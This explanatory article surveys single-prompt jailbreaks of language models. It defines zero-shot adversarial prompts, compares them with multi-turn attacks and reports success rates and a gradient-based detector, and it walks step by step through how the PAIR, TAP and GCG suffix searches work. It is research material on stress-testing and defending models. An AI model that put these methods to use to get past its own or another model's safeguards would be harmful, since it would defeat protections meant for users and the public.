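# Single-prompt attacks on large language models: gibberish suffixes, small rewordings and social engineering

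## What is a zero-shot adversarial prompt?

A zero-shot adversarial prompt is a single message that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It follows no earlier conversation and includes no worked examples. Some end in a string of unreadable characters. Others change a few letters or words in a plain request, or use a story or a false claim of authority to make a forbidden request look acceptable. These prompts became widely known soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when users began sharing successful ones on social media.

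### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, if the text so far consists of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, the probability of a particular continuation of $H$ tokens is

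$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of a model's reply depends on everything before it, including the reply's own opening words. A reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. Many attacks are designed only to influence those first few tokens.

The user's message is only part of the text that the model receives. The chatbot's software inserts it into a chat template, whose fixed tokens mark who is speaking and where the model's reply begins. In the typical layout that Zou and colleagues describe, a system prompt with the operator's general instructions comes first, followed by a user marker, the user's message and an assistant marker, after which the model starts to write. The user controls only the message. The model receives all of this as one sequence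 of tokens and learns to treat the parts differently only through training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), safety training usually means adjusting the pretrained model with human judgements of its replies and feedback from other AI systems. The model learns to make the tokens that open a refusal very probable after certain requests, but safety training does not delete what it learned in pretraining. Many companies also run filters over messages and replies, but these are not part of the model.

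### Jailbreaks and adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a sequence of them, that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model avoids, submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, writes the modification as a transformation, $P_{\mathrm{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}})$, and counts the attack as successful when a judge decides that the reply fulfils the intent of $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$. The judge compares the reply with the original request because the modified prompt may look nothing like it. If the model misreads the modified prompt and writes about something else, it has not complied. Wei and colleagues did not score replies for accuracy, so a jailbreak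 in their sense can still produce useless advice.

The broader term "adversarial prompt" covers any text that someone writes or computes to make a model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent, such as leaking personal information.

The word "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where researchers had shown by 2014 that small changes to a picture could drastically change a model's output. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an ordinary input plus a perturbation that provokes an incorrect output, and a universal attack as a perturbation that works on arbitrary inputs. Zou and colleagues applied these ideas to chatbots. Attacks on text are much harder to find than attacks on images, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount but can only swap one whole token for another. Wei and colleagues point out that the aim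 also differs, since an attack on an image classifier causes a mistake, while a jailbreak draws out an ability that the model really has. Zou and colleagues noted that hardly anyone uses the best defences from computer vision in practice, because they are slow, make the model worse at its ordinary work and stop only a narrow range of attacks.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, which are known as "shots". Language models can pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a prompt with pairs of English words and their French translations, after which the model will translate the next English word. Research on attacks uses the term "zero-shot" in two ways.

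In its more common use, "zero-shot" describes the message that reaches the target. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (Hua and Wei, 2025) uses "zero-shot jailbreaking" to mean sending Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a request with an adversarial suffix and no demonstrations of a model complying. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in the same way. It found that a computed suffix greatly raises the probability of a harmful reply "zero-shot", but has much less effect once examples fill the prompt.

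A prompt sent as one message is not necessarily zero-shot. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, sends a single query in which up to hundreds of invented exchanges come before the real request, each showing an assistant answering a question it should refuse. On some tasks, the method failed completely against Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. For single-prompt attacks, "zero-shot" therefore has to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples and follows no earlier turns of the kind that multi-turn attacks rely on.

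Elsewhere, "zero-shot" describes the prompt given to an attacking model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. In their zero-shot method, the attacking model's prompt was only the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no sample questions. They collected half a million questions this way, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, more than 18,000 in all. In a "few-shot" version, they added five of the earlier questions to the attacking model's prompt, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In both versions, the chatbot under test received a single question. HarmBench, a widely used collection of attacks and test requests, uses the same label, and *Mission Impossible* (2024) lists "Zero-Shot"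 among its methods alongside suffix searches and persuasion. A row marked "ZS" in a HarmBench table reports results for this one method, not for single-prompt attacks as a class.

Neither meaning concerns transfer, which is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made on. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) generated attacks on a smaller version of Llama 2 and tried them on a larger one, where the added text was much less effective at drawing the model's focus away from the harmful words in the request. A suffix computed and used on the same version of Llama 2 is zero-shot by Hua and Wei's standard, since it contains no demonstrations, but it involves no transfer.

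### What the prompts look like

Suppose a restaurant instructs its chatbot never to reveal the soup recipe. Three kinds of single message might make the chatbot reveal it.

A customer could ask for the recipe and add an adversarial suffix, a string of meaningless tokens that an algorithm has selected to make the model more likely to comply. The best-known algorithm for finding one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps one token at a time. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) gives a harmless demonstration in which researchers computed gibberish prompts that made models write out chosen passages, including a sentence identifying a species of moth.

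The customer could instead keep the question's meaning but change how it is written, with misspellings, odd spacing, a translation, different phrasing or an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The customer could also use social engineering, by claiming to be the new head chef who has lost the recipe card or by asking for a short story in which a cook reads the recipe aloud.

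*Attack Atlas* (2024), a guide for people who test AI systems, uses much the same families but calls them specialised tokens, encoded interactions and social hacking. It adds a category for overloading the prompt, which includes many-shot attacks, and warns that attackers mix techniques and that the categories overlap. Lin and colleagues instead separate token-level attacks, which add suffixes or otherwise manipulate tokens, from prompt-level attacks, which work by misrepresentation. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sort prompts by whether they come from computation on another model, from fixed templates, or from a language model acting as the attacker. The same prompt can therefore appear under several headings in the literature.

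In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's replies. An attacker can combine the two by computing a suffix on an open model and trying it on a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023 against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A universal jailbreak is one attack that works across many different harmful requests. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of tested requests, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks.

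### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection, as many people now use the phrase, a third party plants the text and the user is innocent. If someone asks the restaurant's chatbot to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to print the recipe, the attacker is the page's author.

People do not use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" consistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a blog post, reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the two by how the text reaches the model. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, in which text from a web form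 runs as a database command. Jailbreaking attacks the safety measures inside the model itself. By these definitions, the customer who extracts the soup recipe has performed a prompt injection, because the rule was in the developer's prompt. Only a request that conflicts with the model's safety training would require a jailbreak.

Luo and Han, by contrast, follow the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. They call an attack direct when the user submits the malicious prompt and indirect when the prompt arrives through outside content. According to the OECD, the taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), covers direct injection, indirect injection and misuse. Figures for "prompt injection" may therefore include or exclude jailbreaks, depending on the source's definition.

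### Why safety training leaves gaps

The most widely cited general explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

Wei and colleagues named one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In one of their attacks, the user asks the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because texts that open with enthusiastic agreement rarely turn into refusals. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. Another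 of their attacks forbids the words models usually use to refuse. When they reversed the rules so that the prompt invited apologies, it elicited no forbidden behaviour on any request in their set. These tests are good evidence that the attacks work because of what the instructions say, and not merely because they are long or strange.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model learns abilities that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, an encoding that large models learn during pretraining well enough to follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably includes few or no Base64 examples, and the model fails to refuse. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best. This kind of attack needs a model capable enough to understand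 the disguised request, so Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. A more capable model understands more languages, ciphers and formats, and safety training has to cover them all. They also argued that scale would not remove competing objectives, because that conflict comes from what developers train the model to do.

Explanations this broad might seem to fit any attack in hindsight, so Wei and colleagues used the two principles to design new attacks, which outperformed the jailbreaks then in circulation. Against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, the new attacks succeeded on all 32 requests from a set based on the developers' own safety tests. That success rate applies to models of that time, but later results fit the pattern. Luo and Han found that well-known role-play personas did worse than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet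 4, probably because developers had since trained models against those personas. They also found that some requests in disguised formats did far better than the plain request.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of mismatched generalisation to compound attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis, and says the specific reasons why a given attack defeats a given safeguard are poorly understood. Both ideas describe the conditions under which refusal fails, but not what changes inside the model when it does.

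## How does a single-prompt attack differ from one spread over a conversation?

A multi-turn attack does in several messages what a single-prompt attack tries to do in one, and it uses the model's replies along the way. The customer who wants the soup recipe could ask what goes into the soup, then why it tastes smoky, and then how much of each ingredient a cook would need for four people. The customer can then piece the recipe together from the answers without ever having asked for it.

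### What changes over several turns

In a single-prompt attack, the attacker writes the whole message but has only one chance to get it right. In an attack spread over a conversation, the model writes part of the text. The attacker cannot choose the model's replies, but can read each one before deciding what to ask next, and can drop a line of questioning if the model refuses.

The two kinds of attack also differ in the text the model has in its context when it should refuse. A single prompt contains both the request and its disguise, and the first few tokens of the model's reply largely determine whether it complies. In a conversation, the critical message comes after several exchanges in which the model has already helped, and those earlier replies influence what it writes next. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, describe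 this as a pull towards coherence with earlier replies, and report high success rates against GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a multi-turn attack that exploits it. Training text contains few examples of someone answering a series of questions and then refusing a closely related one.

Developers cannot simply train this tendency away. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, points out that these attacks depend on a chatbot's ability to build up context and work out what the user wants, which is also what makes it useful. Many safety measures are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one turn.

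A filter that inspects a single-prompt attack can see the whole attack, although it may be disguised. When an attack is spread over a conversation, a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it because each message looks harmless on its own. A filter that checks all the messages together has to detect faint signs of the attack in a lot of harmless text. Checking the model's replies helps, but only once the model has started to produce the harmful content.

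A ready-made single prompt is the easiest attack to use, since it takes one query and anyone can copy it. A conversation takes several queries and a person or program to steer it. According to *One-Shot is Enough* (2025), multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers work well but take a lot of time and manual effort. However, finding a single prompt that works can also take a lot of effort.

### Finding a prompt and delivering it

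An attacker may query a model dozens of times to find one message that succeeds. This is still a single-prompt attack if each attempt starts a new conversation, because the model has no record of the earlier failures. Two well-known methods, PAIR and TAP, work this way.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It uses one language model to attack another in a loop:

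1. The attacking model writes a candidate prompt for a given request.
2. The target model answers it in a fresh conversation.
3. A judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it does not, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacking model, which writes a new candidate.

In PAIR, the attacking model keeps the full history of attempts, while the target answers each prompt without any context. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these attack loops in parallel with at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. They allowed GCG, the suffix search, about 256,000 queries. PAIR needs only the target's replies, and its prompts are readable text that relies on persuasion and role-play.

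TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, adds branches to the loop. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of each surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR as roughly a single chain of this tree. In the paper's tests on GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Branching accounts for most of the extra success, and pruning for most of the reduction in queries. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the number of queries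 nearly doubled. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024.

More rounds of searching can raise the success rate even though the target receives only one message at a time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran PAIR with role-play instructions against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and reported success on 19% of requests after one round, 42% after two and 53% after three.

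Researchers disagree on whether PAIR is a single-turn or multi-turn attack. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, list it with the multi-turn attacks because they treat each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists it with the single-turn methods and notes that the target cannot see the attack history. The single-turn label fits better here, because the target has to refuse or comply based on one message.

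The *AI Security Leaderboard* from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between static and dynamic attacks. A dynamic method repeatedly changes an attack against a live target, using the target's replies or internals to find something that works on that model. Other researchers call such attacks adaptive. A static attack is complete before it reaches the target. An attack written by a language model is still static if that model never sees the target's response. GCG is dynamic because it searches using the target's gradients, but a suffix it finds on an open model becomes a static attack when someone sends it unchanged to a closed one.

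How an attacker finds an attack and how the attacker delivers it are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | A role-play prompt copied from a forum | A prompt with scripted follow-ups |
| **Dynamic** | PAIR, TAP, GCG | A conversation steered by the model's replies |

Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They explain that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to level off, but that a separate search for every request would have cost too much across their whole test. Static attacks were cheap where they worked. The study defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of risk. In July 2026, the estimated cost of finding one was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini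 3.1 Pro. A model that passes this test may still be vulnerable to dynamic attacks.

### Borderline cases

Some single-prompt attacks imitate a conversation. The best-known is many-shot jailbreaking, which uses invented exchanges. The attacker writes the assistant's replies too, so the model does not have to comply with anything before the real request. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* kept the final question fixed, added up to 48 examples, and measured the probability the model gave to a harmful answer. Far fewer examples can be enough against a weak model. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024), an optimised version of the attack approached a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with eight examples. By contrast, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that o1-mini and o1-preview, two early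 OpenAI models that reason before answering, were only slightly susceptible to the many-shot attack on requests for misuse.

An attacker can also fabricate the earlier turns. Many AI services are stateless, meaning they keep no record of the conversation between requests, so the user's software sends the whole history each time. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) showed that an attacker can submit a history containing replies the model never gave. These replies occupy the part of the chat template that normally holds the model's own words, so the model receives, in a single request, what looks like a conversation in which it has already agreed to help. A service that keeps its own copy of each conversation and ignores the user's version does not have this weakness.

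Conversely, a static attack can take more than one turn. Timm and colleagues allowed some of their attacks to send a scripted second message, such as a general request for more detail, whatever the model had replied. They count these attacks as static because nothing in them adapts to the target. Some of their attacks also included fabricated history. Their results therefore describe static attacks in general, only some of which were strictly single prompts.

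None of these three kinds is zero-shot, since each involves worked examples, earlier turns or later turns. But a conversation condensed into one message can be zero-shot. *One-Shot is Enough* took multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers and used simple formatting rules to combine the attacker's messages into a single prompt. The combined prompts remained effective and often did better than the original conversations. In those cases, the content the testers had worked out over several turns mattered more than the model's replies.

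### Success rates on the same models

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%. That number matches the highest result in a report Cisco published in May. In that report, the result is for a version of Grok and covers many kinds of harmful request, not only those about biological weapons.

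The May report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), does have a single-turn baseline. It tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single prompts on each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows results for nine of the models.

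| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

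A low success rate for single-turn attacks did not guarantee a low rate for multi-turn ones. GPT-5.4 looked almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 against single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate. The three Amazon models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single prompts. Gradual escalation, the strategy people most associate with multi-turn attacks, had the lowest average success rate of the five that Conley and Chang compared, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%.

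The size of these gaps is harder to interpret because Conley and Chang do not describe the single prompts and the conversations as matched sets with the same goals. Some of the difference could come from the requests rather than the number of turns. They also chose many prompts because models found them difficult, and they tested the models without the extra filters and instructions of finished products. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, which the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive dates to November 2025, agreed with most of the table. Cisco puts the models' multi-turn success rates at two to ten times their single-turn rates, and the highest multi-turn rate at 92.8%, for Mistral Large-2.

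*MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two more closely, using the same harmful intents in both forms and allowing one attempt at each. Conversations succeeded more often overall. In the five categories where single prompts had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%, although those categories also had the most room to improve. *AutoAdv* (2025), which proposed an automated multi-turn attack, reported success rates of 86% within five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts.

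One attempt at a conversation still gives the attacker several queries and several replies to learn from, so a fairer test would allow single-prompt methods the same number of queries. *Not All Turns Matter* does roughly this, limiting conversations to five turns and allowing PAIR up to five queries. The choice of judge can also distort a comparison. When *MT-JailBench* scored the same conversations with different judges, the measured success rates changed substantially because the judges differed on when partial progress counts as success.

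The most direct evidence on what the earlier turns contribute comes from Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took successful multi-turn attacks, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation where the model wrote fresh replies. If $v_j$ is the attack's score at turn $j$, and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, the "effective horizon" is

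$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=\min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k}\geq v_j-\epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small permitted loss. In other words, it is the smallest number of final messages that does about as well as the whole conversation. Dividing it by $j$ gives the share of the messages that the attack still needed.

For two-turn attacks, that share can only be a half or one. The averages were 0.73 for one attack method and 0.68 for another, so about 54% and 64% of the successful attacks needed only their last message and were in effect single-prompt attacks. Among 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average share was 0.51, so the longer attacks usually depended on some of the preceding conversation. Wei, Lee and Erichson caution that the deleted messages may still have been needed to discover the later ones. A conversation therefore helps the attacker partly by letting them learn from failed attempts,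 as PAIR does, and partly by building up context.

### A single-prompt detector in dialogue

Sheta and colleagues tested how a defence designed for single prompts copes with conversations. The defence, GradSafe, pairs a user's message with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which here shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe scores a message by its similarity to a reference direction from known harmful prompts:

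$$S(x)=\cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x\oplus t,t),\ \mathbf{g}_{\mathrm{unsafe}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the message, $t$ is the compliant opening, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on that opening, $\theta_S$ is the set of parameters most relevant to safety, and $\mathbf{g}_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ is the reference direction. To apply the method to dialogue, Sheta and colleagues scored overlapping groups, or windows, of the user's messages and gave each conversation the highest score among its windows. They left out the model's replies to catch an attack before the model answered.

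AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With windows of three messages, the detector reached 0.98 at separating 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from harmless conversations written by an AI. When 2,000 real chatbot conversations replaced the AI-written ones, its AUC fell to 0.76. An alarm threshold chosen on the AI-written conversations would have flagged about 91% of the real ones.

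On real conversations, the detector did best when it scored each message separately, with an AUC of 0.81, and worst or nearly so when it scored the whole history at once, with 0.74. Sheta and colleagues suggest that this is because the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones.

The detector did no better than chance on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for windows of three messages. The attacker's messages looked more innocent than ordinary users' messages because the harmful content typically appeared in the model's replies. In another 51 cases, the attack software had crashed and left only the original request, a single explicit prompt. Including those cases raised the single-message AUC to 0.59.

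Scoring messages one at a time does not work on every model. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no version of the detector did much better than chance on the human-written attacks, and the best result, 0.59, came from scoring the whole conversation history.

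## How is a gibberish suffix found?

A program finds the suffix by trial and error. GCG, an algorithm Zou and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a placeholder after the request, such as a row of exclamation marks. At each step it tests several hundred versions that differ by one token and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search doesn't reward meaning, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. GCG is a white-box method, so attackers have to run it on open models.

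### Why the search targets the opening words

GCG needs a number to improve, and that number is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything the model receives, including the chat template, the request and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$-token opening the attacker wants. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce that opening, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. The algorithm may change only the suffix. For the restaurant's chatbot, the opening could be "Sure, here is the soup recipe".

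Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting only the opening of an answer rather than the whole answer. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to produce one other than the one the attacker wrote down. A suffix fitted to one complete answer would also be useless for any other request. When the suffix targets only the opening, the attacker relies on the model to continue as it began.

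An even shorter target would be the single word "Sure". Earlier attacks on models that accept images often succeeded by targeting only the first token. With text, however, the search might find a suffix that, for instance, tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would say "Sure" and then tell the joke. GCG's target therefore repeats the request, so that the model agrees to what the attacker asked for.

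### From gradients to candidate swaps

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing one token of an existing suffix offers 640,000 options. Finding the exact loss for each would mean running the model 640,000 times, so the search uses the gradient to narrow the options.

A gradient describes the effect of small, smooth changes, but a token can only be replaced whole. To use gradients anyway, researchers write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for all others. The model normally looks up a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, in a table. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, multiplying the one-hot vector by that table gives the same result, and a multiplication has a gradient while a lookup does not. One backward pass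 through the model then estimates how the loss would change if the token at any one position were replaced with any other token in the vocabulary.

The method comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it on a program that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them by topic. Changing one letter of "mood" made the program label a story about Soweto's 100th birthday as science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. HotFlip chooses each change by its estimated effect, without first checking the exact loss of the alternatives.

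*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added that check. It works on one position at a time, using the gradient to shortlist tokens, then running the model on each and keeping the best. The researchers wanted to find out what language models had learned in pretraining, not to make them misbehave. In one task, the language model RoBERTa had to classify film reviews as positive or negative by filling in a blank after the review. The best prompt the search found put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" before the blank and reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

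GCG makes one change to AutoPrompt, which is to draw its candidates from every position at once. Each step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Pick a random batch of swaps from all the shortlists together.
4. Run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
5. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss.

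The published algorithm applies the best swap it tested even if that makes the suffix slightly worse, so the suffix can keep getting worse for a while.

### A step worked by hand

Consider a toy model whose vocabulary, apart from its replies, consists of "!", "tea", "sun" and "moon". The attacker wants it to begin its reply with "Hello" and has a suffix of two tokens, currently "! !". In a real model, an embedding contains thousands of numbers, but here each token has only one: 0 for "!", −1 for "tea", 1 for "sun" and 2 for "moon". If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the numbers in the two positions, let the loss be

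$$\mathcal{L}=0.2+\tfrac{1}{2}(s-2)^2,\qquad s=\tfrac{1}{2}v_1+2v_2$$

At the start, $s$ is 0 and the loss is 2.2, which means the model outputs "Hello" with a probability of about 11%. The gradient is −1 for the first position and −4 for the second. Multiplying a position's gradient by the change in its token's number gives the estimated effect of a swap.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss afterwards | Probability of "Hello" |
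|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" in position 1 | +1 | 3.3 | 4% |
| "sun" in position 1 | −1 | 1.3 | 27% |
| "moon" in position 1 | −2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| "tea" in position 2 | +4 | 8.2 | under 0.1% |
| "sun" in position 2 | −4 | 0.2 | 82% |
| "moon" in position 2 | −8 | 2.2 | 11% |

Swapping "moon" into position 2 does not lower the loss, although it has by far the best estimate. The loss falls as $s$ approaches 2 and rises again beyond it, and "moon" takes $s$ to 4, where the loss is as high as it was at the start. The estimated drop of 8 is clearly impossible, since the loss starts at only 2.2, but the estimates correctly rule out "tea" in both positions.

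A method that relied only on the estimates would choose "moon" in position 2 and gain nothing. AutoPrompt, if it were working on position 1, would test the shortlisted tokens there and choose "moon", which gives "Hello" a probability of 50%. GCG would shortlist "sun" and "moon" for both positions and test a random selection of the four swaps. If the selection included "sun" in position 2, GCG would adopt it and raise the probability of "Hello" to 82%.

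### The search at full scale

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and shortlisted 256 replacements for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. They tested 512 of these at each step and ran the search for 500 steps, so one attack took about 256,000 evaluations of the model. Those evaluations take up nearly all the computing time, because the gradient needs only one backward pass per step.

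The overshoot in the toy example is a serious problem in real models too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write GCG's estimate as the first part of a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a known point:

$$\mathcal{L}(x^{(t\to i)})\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+\mathbf{g}_t^{\top}(\mathbf{W}_E[i]-\mathbf{v}_t)$$

The left-hand side is the loss after token $i$ replaces the token at position $t$. On the right, $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at that position, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the embedding of the current token, and $\mathbf{W}_E[i]$ is the embedding of the replacement. The approximation is good only when the two embeddings are close, which they may not be. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the estimate combines the direction of a change with its size. A distant token can therefore outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction.

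Li and colleagues compared the gradient's estimated ranking of the shortlisted tokens with the true ranking. Agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. The gradient is therefore almost no help in choosing the best token on the list, which explains why GCG has to test so many. It may still be useful for drawing up the shortlist, which this test did not examine. When Li and colleagues penalised tokens for being far from the current one, agreement rose to 0.285.

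The modified search also favours the highest-ranked tokens and never tests the same suffix twice. Repeated tests had wasted about 6% of GCG's effort. With all three changes and 32,000 evaluations, the modified search scored 66.0% against Llama-2-7B, about the same as the 65.5% that standard GCG reached with 256,000. The time per attack fell from 49 minutes to 7. Favouring the highest-ranked tokens hardly helped without the distance penalty, as expected if the original ranking was close to random.

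Other papers try to speed up other parts of the search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks on tokens typically use gradients only as guidance, and it replaces the backward pass with a simple linear prediction of the gradients from the model's internal activity. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights smoothly at every position together, which avoids testing swaps one by one. It then takes the token with the greatest weight at each position.

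### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix that took 256,000 evaluations to find is more useful if it works on more than one request. To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for a set of training requests $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(m)}$, each with its own target opening, and searches for the single suffix $p$ that makes the total as small as possible:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_j\!\left(x^{(j)}\,\Vert\,p\right)$$

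The symbol $\Vert$ means that the suffix follows the request. At each step, the algorithm also scales the gradients for the different requests so that no single request dominates, then adds them up. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

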